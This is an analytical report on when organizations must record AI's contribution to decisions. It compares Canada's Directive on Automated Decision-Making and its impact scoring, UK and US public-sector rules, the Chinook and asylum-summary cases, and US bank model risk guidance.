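# Deciding which AI-assisted decisions are significant enough to record

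## What a recording threshold decides

A recording threshold is the test for whether an organization must record AI's part in a decision, and some thresholds also set how detailed the record has to be. Organizations need one because of partial contribution, where AI affects a decision that a human formally makes. For example, software condenses a file, sorts a list or suggests an answer, and a person then makes the decision and puts their name to it. An organization knows when a machine has decided alone, but with partial contribution the finished case file can look the same whether the official had a great deal of help from AI or none.

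Decision-making is already among the most common uses of AI in specialist and supported housing in the UK, alongside administration and research, according to a survey in Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026). Only eight of 33 respondents had evaluated their use of AI. Housing Digital's *Homeless Link tests AI to ease admin burden* (2026) reports that Homeless Link, an English charity for organizations that work with homeless people, has won a grant to develop AI for case management, and that three organizations are piloting the software.

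### Three kinds of record

A system inventory lists the AI systems or models an organization uses, but not the individual decisions made with them. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) publishes one for its own use of AI. Each row gives a use case, its description, its status and the technique behind it. One row covers Google Gemini in staff email and documents. It shows that archivists have access to Gemini, but not whether they used it for any particular letter.

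An event log is data a system saves automatically as it runs, such as inputs, outputs, times and versions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces a recital to the EU's AI Act that calls for high-risk systems to allow this kind of recording throughout their lifetime. In a housing office, the log might show that at 10:42 a tool took in a 60-page file and returned 300 words to a caseworker's screen, but it would not show whether she read them.

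A decision record is an entry for one decision that sets out what the AI produced, what the human did and why. The EU's Digital Services Act requires something close to this. An online platform that removes a user's post must give the user a statement of the facts, the rule, why the post falls under it, and whether automated means played a part. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. But when Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it, but the result fits the paper's wider observation that organizations tend to keep the evidence and the outcome but lose the step between them.

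That step is hard to record because systems can't capture it automatically. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information that systems capture automatically from information that a person has to enter, such as the reason for an action. In its survey of 100 practitioners, 87% worked in organizations that automatically recorded information about their algorithmic systems, so some form of event log is already common. A decision record takes a caseworker's time on every case, so the choice of threshold matters most for decision records.

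What a record should hold also depends on who will read it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from this point in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, whose framework covers decisions based wholly or partly on automated output. The person affected wants to know about one case. Public Record Office Victoria, the Australian state's archive authority, expects people to ask whether an agency used AI to make the decision, and then whether the system was biased or inaccurate. A housing applicant can learn from an inventory that the office owns a summarizing tool, but she needs a decision record to learn what the tool did to her own application.

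An auditor looks for patterns across many cases, using the inventory to decide where to start. Event logs might show that a tool recommends refusal far more often for applicants from one district, which no single file could show. Organizations also use the same data themselves. Among the practitioners Chappidi and colleagues surveyed, 74% said their organizations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, and 65% said they did so to confirm that it worked or to find faults.

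Brandes recounts that US courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust later explanations. Scholars disagree about whether a court must also see inside the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that a new kind of record is needed because an AI's reasons, if they exist at all, are in activation patterns that humans cannot currently interpret. Cobbe and colleagues hold that a reviewer can usually judge the process without understanding the model, by examining the factors its designers chose, the data that went in and the outputs a human relied on. Their position is more practical when AI contributes only part of a decision, because a caseworker who signs a refusal has her own reasons and can write them down.

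### How duties follow from scope

Few laws directly require a given decision to be logged. Most define which systems or decisions they cover, and those then carry duties to record, notify or explain. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, bases its analysis of UK data protection law on two questions of scope: whether a machine made the decision alone, and whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Allocating housing has a legal effect, so if a machine made the decision alone, the applicant gains specific rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. If a caseworker played a meaningful part, only the general duties of data protection law apply.

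Under public records law, the first question is what officials do with the material. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memorandum to US federal agencies, explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but relying on its output in a decision can. An employee who asks a chatbot some early research questions, changes topic and never uses the answers has probably created no record, even if the platform saved the exchange.

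A recording duty covers only what falls within its scope, so decisions outside it can go unrecorded. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of algorithms in government, is mandatory for central government but not yet for local government, so a council's housing tools need not appear in it. Tools can also be missing where the duty does apply. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, found that neither of the two AI tools the Home Office uses in asylum casework was in the register. Duties within one law can also start at different times. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, while the logging duty that could supply evidence for an explanation will not apply until 2 December 2027.

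### Stakes and contribution

Thresholds differ mainly in what they measure. A stakes test measures how much the decision matters to the people affected, while a contribution test measures how much the AI output shaped the decision. Either test gives poor results when used alone.

Suppose software chooses what time a housing office texts applicants about their appointments, and no person reviews the choice. Because AI makes the whole decision, a test based on AI's contribution would require a record of every text, even though hardly anyone will ever want to read those records.

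Asylum casework is the opposite case. Home Office caseworkers use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize the transcript of an applicant's interview, then grant or refuse asylum. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents the tool as an aid. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer that decision makers cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). By that account AI contributes little, so a test based on its contribution might not require a record of the decision, even though the decision can send someone back to danger.

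Alsherif and Deen dispute the account. They argue that the tool generates the text a caseworker reads before deciding, and that it can omit facts that matter. In the pilots, 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, the campaign group where Alsherif works, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026. These figures don't show how many decisions a flawed summary changed, since a caseworker may have gone back to the transcript.

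A stakes test would cover the asylum summary without requiring anyone to settle that argument. It would also cover a spelling correction in the refusal letter, because the letter is part of the same grave decision.

Some guidance therefore uses both dimensions, with contribution determining whether the output is kept and stakes determining how much is kept with it. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) advises cities to retain AI summaries, analyses and recommendations that "directly informed" an official action for as long as the related case file. It also advises them to keep more detailed logs, and hold them longer, where AI informs permits, enforcement or eligibility for a service.

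Regulators disagree on how much influence counts. New Zealand Government guidance suggests that agencies may need to keep an AI summary of a meeting if staff rely on it to inform decisions, and an AI draft if it "contributed meaningfully" to the final document. State Records of South Australia allows agencies to discard prompts and outputs that are preliminary to the decision-making process. An AI summary of a housing file could meet either description, depending largely on whether reading the file is part of deciding or comes before it.

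### Five test cases

Five cases show how thresholds differ. In each, a caseworker in a public housing office is responsible for deciding an application for a home, and AI performs one task.

1. The summary. AI condenses the applicant's file to a page. The caseworker reads the page and decides. If the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, she may never learn that the letter exists.

2. The queue. AI puts the waiting applications in order. The caseworker reads each full file and reaches her own conclusion, so the AI output has no bearing on her view of the merits. An applicant near the bottom still waits longer, and the suitable homes may have gone by then.

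3. The filter. AI removes some applications before the caseworker opens her list. She makes no decision about them, since she never sees them. For those applicants the removal works as a refusal.

4. The recommendation. AI recommends that the office refuse the application, and the caseworker approves. Her approval may follow an hour with the file or a single click, and the outcome on the system is identical.

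5. The later score. The caseworker writes down her view of the application, and only then does AI give it a score. She can keep her view or change it.

The application matters equally to the applicant in all five cases, so a stakes test based only on the application treats them alike. A contribution test has to distinguish them by how much the AI influenced the decision, which is hard to observe. Someone would need to know what the same caseworker would have decided without the AI output. The case with the later score comes closest to showing this, because the office has the conclusion she recorded before seeing that output.

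Real tools can combine several of these roles. According to the Home Office's evidence to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, its IPIC system identifies immigration cases for possible action and lists them in order of priority, as in the queue. It also makes a recommendation on each case, which a member of staff accepts or rejects. The Home Office says that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, that staff are encouraged to reject recommendations they think inappropriate, and that there are no targets for acceptance. A log of acceptances and rejections would show how often staff rejected recommendations, but not whether they accepted the others after consideration or as a matter of routine.

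### Recording too little and too much

If an organization records too little, the person affected by a decision has to dispute an account that nobody can reconstruct. GovInsider's opinion piece *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* cites as precedents the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software and Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Neither involved generative AI, but in both, a system's version of events became official before anyone had properly questioned it. Recording too little also harms the organization, because a tool looks reliable in the files if staff correct its mistakes without noting the corrections. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a partial record can also mislead investigators by drawing them to the wrong part of the process.

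Recording everything also causes problems. The same authors describe how a mass of poorly chosen information can hide what a reviewer needs and expose people to surveillance. The surveillance risk is considerable in a housing office, where files can contain medical histories and accounts of domestic violence. Staff may also resist. Of the 100 practitioners surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 reported that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it, and one described people altering entries in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing them back after the audit. Most respondents did not report resistance, and of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organization, 50 thought the change was for the better. These are self-reports about algorithmic systems in general, so they can't be used to estimate how often decision records are falsified.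 They do show that falsification is a risk, and a longer form cannot remove it. Nor would the four automatic checks that Brandes built for decision records catch a false record.

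## Algorithmic impact assessments and the stakes of the decision

The case for a stakes test starts from the harm a wrong decision causes. If a housing office wrongly turns a family away, the family has no home, whether AI made the whole decision or only summarized the file the caseworker read. Minor help from AI can also change the result, as when a summary omits the doctor's letter that would have settled the case.

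An office has to choose what to record before anyone knows which files contain a mistake. This also favors a stakes test, because the office already knows what a refusal would mean for the applicant but not how heavily a particular caseworker will rely on the tool on a busy afternoon.

Administrative law also requires more of a decision-making process as the decision becomes more significant, according to the definition of procedural fairness in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat sets administrative rules for Canada's federal government, and this directive governs departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people. It took effect in 2019, and the government last amended it in 2025. The directive is a useful test of the argument because it covers systems that contribute very little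 to a decision.

### Which systems the directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions that a system must meet for the directive to apply. One is that the user must be one of about 97 federal institutions, which exclude the Canada Revenue Agency. Another is that the department must have developed or bought the system after April 1, 2020, or have significantly modified an older one since then.

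The third condition is that the system must play a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The effect does not have to be grave. Examples include assessing a benefit claim, appointing someone to a public service job and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

Full automation, in which the system makes the decision about a client on its own, meets this condition, and so does partial automation, in which the system contributes to a decision. The guide's list of contributions includes a system that "provides information to an officer", assessments that influence the officer, and intermediate decisions that feed into a final one. The system remains in scope even when an officer makes the final decision.

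Fourth, the system must replace or assist human judgment. A set of fixed rules can qualify, even without AI, if people wrote the rules from experience and discretion. Finally, the system must be in production, which includes a pilot whose outputs affect real clients but excludes experiments on sample data.

The guide also gives examples on both sides of the line, and some of them pair off closely:

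| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine has defined | Sorting applications by age or province, under rules in legislation |
| Summarizing client information for an officer who determines eligibility | Summarizing an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
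| Presenting an officer with information matched from several sources | Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field |
| Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Calculating costs from published prices and formulas |

All five of the housing office's uses would be in scope if a federal department adopted them. The summary and the recommendation match listed examples almost word for word. The queue qualifies if the software works out its own criteria for urgency. The filter resembles the guide's résumé-screening tool, which selects candidates for interview. The later score counts too, because the caseworker sees it before she finalizes the decision. Deciding whether a use is in scope doesn't require estimating how much she relied on it.

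The exclusions keep this broad scope from producing absurd results. Clerical tasks are excluded, so correcting the spelling in a refusal letter would probably need no record, although a test based only on the stakes of the decision would require one. Drafting documents is also excluded, as an example of work that does not affect anyone's rights. This exclusion is harder to apply to a tool that drafts the reasons for a refusal, because an officer may adopt the tool's reasons along with its wording.

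Under the exclusion for legislated rules, a system that rejects every applicant under 18 is out of scope if the regulation plainly sets that age limit, even though the system may issue the refusal alone. The rationale is that no one exercises judgment in applying such a rule. But it can be hard for a project team to tell calculation from judgment. Australia's Robodebt software estimated a person's fortnightly earnings by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. The arithmetic was simple, but using an average in place of actual earnings was a choice, and an unlawful one. A team that thought of its system as a calculator could have missed that it was making a choice.

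The government later extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A public servant whose promotion depends partly on a score now has the same protection as a benefit claimant.

### From answers to an impact level

Once a system is in scope, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The points fall into six areas:

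| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The impact level depends on the total as a percentage of 169. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% to 100%.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks, including consultation, data quality and audit trails. A department may deduct 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of these points (62 in practice), and nothing if it earns fewer.

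Suppose a department plans a tool that summarizes applications for a housing benefit, and its answers earn 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 2 for the decision, 30 for impact and 28 for data. These scores are invented, but the scale is the current one. The total is 90, or 53%, which puts the tool at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has 62 mitigation points, a 15% deduction lowers the total to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II, where a human need not make the final decision. With one mitigation point fewer, the tool would stay at Level III.

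Answering "partial" rather than "full" automation changes the score much less. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for each answer about a model that sorts employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. On the earlier questionnaire the department used, "partial automation" accounted for 2 of the project's 30 points. The form shows points only for the chosen answer, so it does not show the score for "full". If "full" were worth twice as much and the weights still held, the housing benefit tool would score 92 before the deduction instead of 90, a rise of 1.2 percentage points on a scale where each level spans about 25. The tool would remain at Level III without the deduction and at Level II with it.

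Once a system is in scope, its degree of automation hardly affects its level. A test of stakes should work this way, but the questionnaire also measures things other than stakes. The decision and impact areas account for only 60 of the 169 points, so a project with the maximum score in both and zero elsewhere would reach 36%, or Level II. No real project would score that way, since almost any decision about a person uses personal data, but the example shows how much the level depends on the technology and the data.

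Most of the points on the employment insurance form also came from data questions, which produced 18 of the 30. Connecting to other IT systems scored 4 points, the same as the combined score for effects on claimants' rights, equality, health and economic interests, each of which the department rated as little or none. World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The percentages therefore depend on the judgment of both the Secretariat and the staff who fill in the form.

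The instructions also require departments to select the option with the fewest points when they don't know the answer to a question. A precautionary test would assign a higher score in such cases, since a team that can't say how long a decision's effects will last has some reason to assume they may last a long time.

The spring 2025 revision improved the questions about systems that contribute only part of a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. That question directly addresses software that filters applicants, because an applicant whom the software removes from a list receives no decision that anyone could rate for its impact.

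### What departments must keep, publish and explain

The impact level determines most of what a department must publish and explain, but the basic duty to document applies at every level. The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft amendments it released for consultation. The final version differs at least in its clause numbering.

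| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | System's decisions and assessments, human overrides, complaints, unexpected impacts | Same | Same | Same |
| Publish | Assessment results and a general explanation of the system | Also a review by at least one qualified expert | Same as Level II | Review by at least two experts |
| Explain to the client | General explanation and ways to challenge the decision | Also the reasons for any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
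| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human decides | Human decides |
| Approve the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Most of the published material is about the system. The assessment, the expert review and the general explanation together resemble a detailed entry in a system inventory and contain nothing about any individual claimant's file.

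Three duties produce information about individual decisions. The department must document what the system decided or assessed, and each time a human overrode the system. From Level II upward, it must also give reasons to any client it refuses, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. This last duty comes closest to a decision record, because the department must know how the officer used the output before it can tell the client.

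The 2023 text required departments to document the "decisions" of automated systems. A system that only summarizes or scores makes no decision, so a department could have concluded that it had nothing to document. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) says the word "assessments" was added to clarify that departments should also document the assessments that support a decision. Although the Secretariat presented this as a clarification, it is the most important change in the review for systems that contribute only partly to a decision.

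The new wording still leaves gaps. The department documents an override when an officer rejects a recommendation, but if she accepts it, the file does not show how closely she looked at the case. The duty to give reasons helps when an applicant is refused. Nobody has to explain how the officer used the output when an applicant gets what she asked for, so an auditor looking for applicants whom the system wrongly favored has less evidence.

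According to the employment insurance project's answers, for example, the system's audit trail recorded every recommendation or decision and the system version that produced it, and the department had a process for logging overrides. But the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations, and the audit trail did not identify the authorized decision-maker. The department therefore had a good event log but would have needed more to reconstruct an individual decision.

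These answers also count toward the mitigation score, so good logging can help a department earn the 15% deduction and, if its score is near a boundary, a lower level with fewer duties. This is partly reasonable, because a system with a full audit trail is easier to correct. But it also allows a department to use the quality of its records to justify having a machine, rather than a person, make the final decision.

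### Chinook

Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced in 2018 for applications such as study permits and visitor visas. It draws applicants' details from the department's main case system and lists them in rows, so an officer can work through many applications without opening each one in that system. It can also flag chosen keywords and generate standard refusal wording.

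IRCC did not treat Chinook as an automated decision system under the directive. It has maintained that the tool uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithm and leaves every decision to an officer. Under the present scope guide, none of these points would be enough to exclude the tool. The directive covers more than AI, it applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and presenting an officer with information from several sources is one of the listed examples. Flagging keywords in an application also seems to assist an officer's judgment.

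Chinook's age gives IRCC a better argument. The tool predates April 2020, so the directive would apply only if the department has significantly modified it since then. Upgrading its analytical functions or using it for a different service would count as a significant modification, but routine maintenance would not. The cut-off spares departments from reassessing every older system, but it is unrelated to the stakes of the decision, since a refused study permit matters as much to the student however old the software is.

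IRCC has published assessments of other tools on Canada's Open Government Portal, including one first released in January 2022 for a model that sorts visitor visa applications and one released in March 2025 for a processing aid that helps staff with administrative tasks on immigration files. The second is especially hard to reconcile with the view that only tools with decision-making algorithms need an assessment.

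The disposal of officers' working notes is a more serious problem for record-keeping. In an affidavit for a Federal Court case, *Ocran v. Canada*, an IRCC official said that officers transfer their decisions and reasons to the main case system, but the department does not keep the spreadsheets or the working notes in them. The official file therefore contains an outcome and an explanation, but not the spreadsheet row the officer was looking at, so an applicant who suspects that a document never reached the officer's screen has no way to check.

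Bringing Chinook under the directive would have solved only part of this problem. The duty to document covers what a system decides or assesses, which could include a keyword flag or a generated paragraph, but not an officer's own notes. To keep those notes, IRCC would need a records rule for the human part of the decision, which the directive barely covers beyond overrides and the reasons for refusals.

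In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man whose work permit application had been refused argued before the Federal Court that Chinook had made the decision. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which goes further than IRCC's own description of Chinook, but held that this did not affect the outcome. The court had to decide from the record whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, whether or not anyone had used AI.

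Judging a decision on its recorded reasons is a fair answer to the claim that software taints every decision it is used in. If the officer's reasons are sound and respond to the evidence, the applicant has little to complain about. But this approach is a less satisfactory guide to record-keeping, because the court depends on what the department chose to record. Standard refusal wording can look reasonable in a single file. Showing whether officers chose it to fit the applicant would require recording where the wording came from and comparing many files.

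### "Significant influence" and "principal basis"

British and American rules also start with decisions that matter to the public, but both set a threshold for the AI's role as well. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that have a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect, and separately covers tools that interact directly with the public, such as chatbots. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

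The three rules treat the housing summary differently. Canada's rule covers it because it gives information to an officer. In the UK, someone must judge whether condensing a file significantly influences the decision, and reasonable people will disagree. Under the American wording, the answer may depend on how much of the file the caseworker reads. The summary is arguably the principal basis for her decision if she reads nothing else, but probably not if she also reads the whole file. The agency would have to predict her habits before it deployed the tool, or find out afterwards and reclassify it.

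A tool that orders the queue of cases is even harder to classify. An agency that looked only at the caseworker's decision on the merits would leave the tool out, while one that treated the ordering as an action in its own right might include it. Canada's guide lists triage among the covered activities, so the question doesn't arise there.

The narrower wording lets an agency with hundreds of minor tools concentrate on those most likely to do damage, but it also lets a department leave out a tool that outsiders would consider important. The Home Office's two asylum tools are absent from the UK register, and readers can't tell from the register whether officials judged the tools' influence insignificant or had not got round to making an entry.

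An entry under the UK standard describes a tool, and the American safeguards mainly concern testing, monitoring and oversight of a system, so neither rule creates a decision record. Canada's directive is broader in scope and requires documentation of what the system produced as well as a description of the system.

### Departments that classify themselves

The scope is broad, but each Canadian department decides whether its own tool assists judgment. Under the guide, a department that is unsure whether a decision is administrative should consult its own legal services. Its staff then answer the questions that set the impact level. Critics can object that the scope is less broad in practice than it appears, since a department that wants fewer duties can call its tool a calculator, or keep it in scope and rate the impact as low.

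The employment insurance project shows how much room a department has in classifying its automation. The project's model predicts whether recalculating a claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close recalculations in the last group, subject to random manual checks and to a full recalculation if the claimant asked about the file. It classified this as partial automation, in which the system supports an officer. But no officer is involved when the model closes a recalculation and nobody checks it. The model then works like the housing office's filter, and the closure looks much more like a decision the system makes alone.

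The department reported that the model correctly identifies unchanged claims 90% of the time. The worst case it described was a claimant who is due a higher benefit but whose claim the model labels as unchanged. It still rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as little or none, and said that claimants were not particularly vulnerable. Each answer is defensible on its own, since most errors may involve small sums. Together they produced a Level I rating, which requires no expert review, so no independent reviewer had to check the answers.

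Defenders of the directive can reply that officials must classify tools under any threshold, and that a broad threshold leaves less room for dispute. An auditor can quickly establish whether a tool shows client information to an officer who is deciding a claim. Whether the tool's influence was significant is a matter of opinion, and the department has the best access to the evidence, so a contribution test would give the same officials more discretion.

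Publication also opens the classification to challenge. The weaknesses in the employment insurance assessment are visible because the department had to publish its answers and the score for each. The fourth review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The stated goal was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the Secretariat did not think self-classification was working well enough on its own.

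The reply is persuasive for systems that departments have assessed but much weaker for those they have ruled out. A department that decides its tool is out of scope publishes no answers for anyone to criticize. Chinook came to wide attention through litigation, after officers had been using it for years. Departments could narrow this gap by publishing a short list of the tools they have judged out of scope but use on files about people, with a one-sentence explanation for each. This would take far less work than a full assessment and give outsiders something specific to dispute.

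## Financial model rules and the importance of the model

Bank regulators start with the model, whereas Canada's directive starts with a decision about a person and works back to the system behind it. A large bank makes millions of decisions a year about loans, prices and suspicious payments, many of them with the same few models. If one of those models treats a blank income field as zero, its output will be wrong for every applicant who left the field blank, and the bank can fix them all by repairing the model once. Someone reading the files one by one might never notice the fault, because each file would give low income as the reason for refusal, which would look reasonable.

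Other faults can't be seen in any single decision. If a model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default, whether she defaults doesn't show whether the estimate was right. But of 20,000 borrowers with that score, about 1,000 should default, and if 1,600 do, the model is underestimating the risk. The bank can discover this by comparing the predictions stored in an event log with the later repayments in its loan accounts, without an officer's written account of each loan.

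### How the US guidance ranks models

The main American text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17, 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It addresses model risk, the potential for models to cause financial harm, for instance when a bank acts on a bad estimate.

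A bank first has to decide whether a tool is a model. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also covered methods based on mathematical theories, so more tools qualified. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the key changes.

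The bank then judges the model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than models with other purposes. Either high exposure or an important purpose can be enough to make a model material.

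Suppose a hypothetical bank with $200 billion in assets has two systems, both complex enough to count as models. One scores applicants for car loans, a portfolio worth $20 billion. The other forecasts how many tellers each branch will need next week.

The loan model has high exposure, since its scores affect a tenth of the bank's assets, and its purpose is to manage credit risk. Both make it material, so the guidance recommends rigorous oversight. The bank would test the model thoroughly during development and validate it by assessing its reliability and limits, generally before anyone uses it. Afterwards, the bank would compare the model's predictions with actual repayments. Experts independent enough to be objective would examine the model critically, and they would need enough influence to get it changed.

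An error in the staffing model leads to long queues or idle tellers. The bank's exposure is small, and the model's purpose is neither regulatory nor financial, so the bank may consider the model immaterial. It may then only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material, such as managers starting to use the forecasts to decide which branches to close.

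A model's materiality does not depend on its technical complexity. The ranking of the staffing and loan models would not change if the first were a large neural network and the second a short scorecard. Under the guidance, complexity raises inherent risk, which the bank considers alongside materiality to judge overall risk. SR 26-2 sets no points or cut-offs for these judgements, unlike the impact levels in Canadian public administration, so each bank decides which models count as material.

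The resulting records describe models rather than individual loans. Banks commonly keep a model inventory, and under SR 26-2 an effective inventory has enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. SR 26-2 has two sentences on documentation, while SR 11-7 was more specific. SR 11-7 listed what an inventory should contain, including each model's purpose, the restrictions on its use and the dates of its validations, and called for documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow.

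### Importance to the bank and importance to the applicant

Materiality measures the stakes for the bank. Suppose the same bank also has $40 million in emergency loans, averaging $800 each. These loans make up only 0.02% of its assets, so the model that scores applicants has low exposure, even though it has approved 50,000 loans and refused an unknown number of others. The model might still be material because of its purpose, which is to manage credit risk. But neither exposure nor purpose accounts for how much an $800 loan matters to a family with no savings.

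A bank has good reason to look for errors that cost it money, and an unexpected rise in defaults will eventually show up in its accounts. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect, because the bank can compare its predictions with actual repayments only for people who got a loan. Statisticians can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but only with assumptions that the bank's own data cannot confirm.

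Exposure also partly resembles a contribution test, since it concerns how much a model's output matters to decisions, but it covers all of the model's uses together. Two officers might use the car loan score differently. One approves or refuses as the score suggests, while the other reads the whole application before looking at the score. The model's exposure, purpose and inventory entry are the same for both, and nothing in SR 26-2 measures how much a score influenced one officer's decision on one loan. If the housing office followed this guidance, it would rank a model the same way whether the caseworker approved its recommendation with a click or saw its score only after writing down her own view.

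SR 11-7 recommended that banks document and analyze overrides, the cases in which staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as a sign that the model needed work. The monitoring section of SR 26-2 has no such passage. Many banks will probably keep documenting and analyzing overrides because it helps them, but the omission is odd in a text that warns of the risk of misusing a sound model. To detect misuse, a bank has to know what staff do with the output, because studying the model's design won't reveal it.

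### Tools outside the guidance

SR 26-2 leaves out many of the tools that might help an officer with a single case. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded both kinds of AI because the technology is novel and changing quickly. A footnote leaves the controls for any excluded tool to the bank's own risk management.

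Moving the housing office's five tasks to a loan department shows the effect most clearly. The guidance doesn't cover a generative model's summary of the application, even if the officer reads nothing else. It covers a queue, a filter, a recommendation or a later score if a complex statistical model produces it, but not if fixed rules or a generative model do. If a bank replaced its statistical scoring model with a language model that recommends approvals, the guidance would therefore no longer cover the tool, even though the decisions would matter just as much to applicants.

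This gap could soon affect more loans. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) describes a report in which the OCC expects banks to consider using more generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions." The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own.

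Even for tools that count as models, the guidance has limited force. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. It is also unenforceable, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism. Having no inventory does not by itself violate SR 26-2, though regulators can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

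The agencies promised to look at AI separately. In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as a plan, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no rules. RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021) covered an earlier request, in which agencies asked institutions how they used and governed AI and what difficulties they had. In a new request, the agencies could usefully ask banks what records they keep when an AI summary or recommendation contributes to an officer's decision.

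In the meantime, the OCC (2026) has issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence," its new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic tools that SR 26-2 excludes. It suggests classifying a tool by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

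That example reverses the priorities of SR 26-2, whose fixed rules exclude a tool regardless of how much power the bank gives it. The OCC also comes closer to a contribution test by considering the transfer of agency, although it classifies a use of AI as a whole. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that before deploying a system, a bank may document what the system is designed to do, which data it can access and when a human must review its work. The firm says the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

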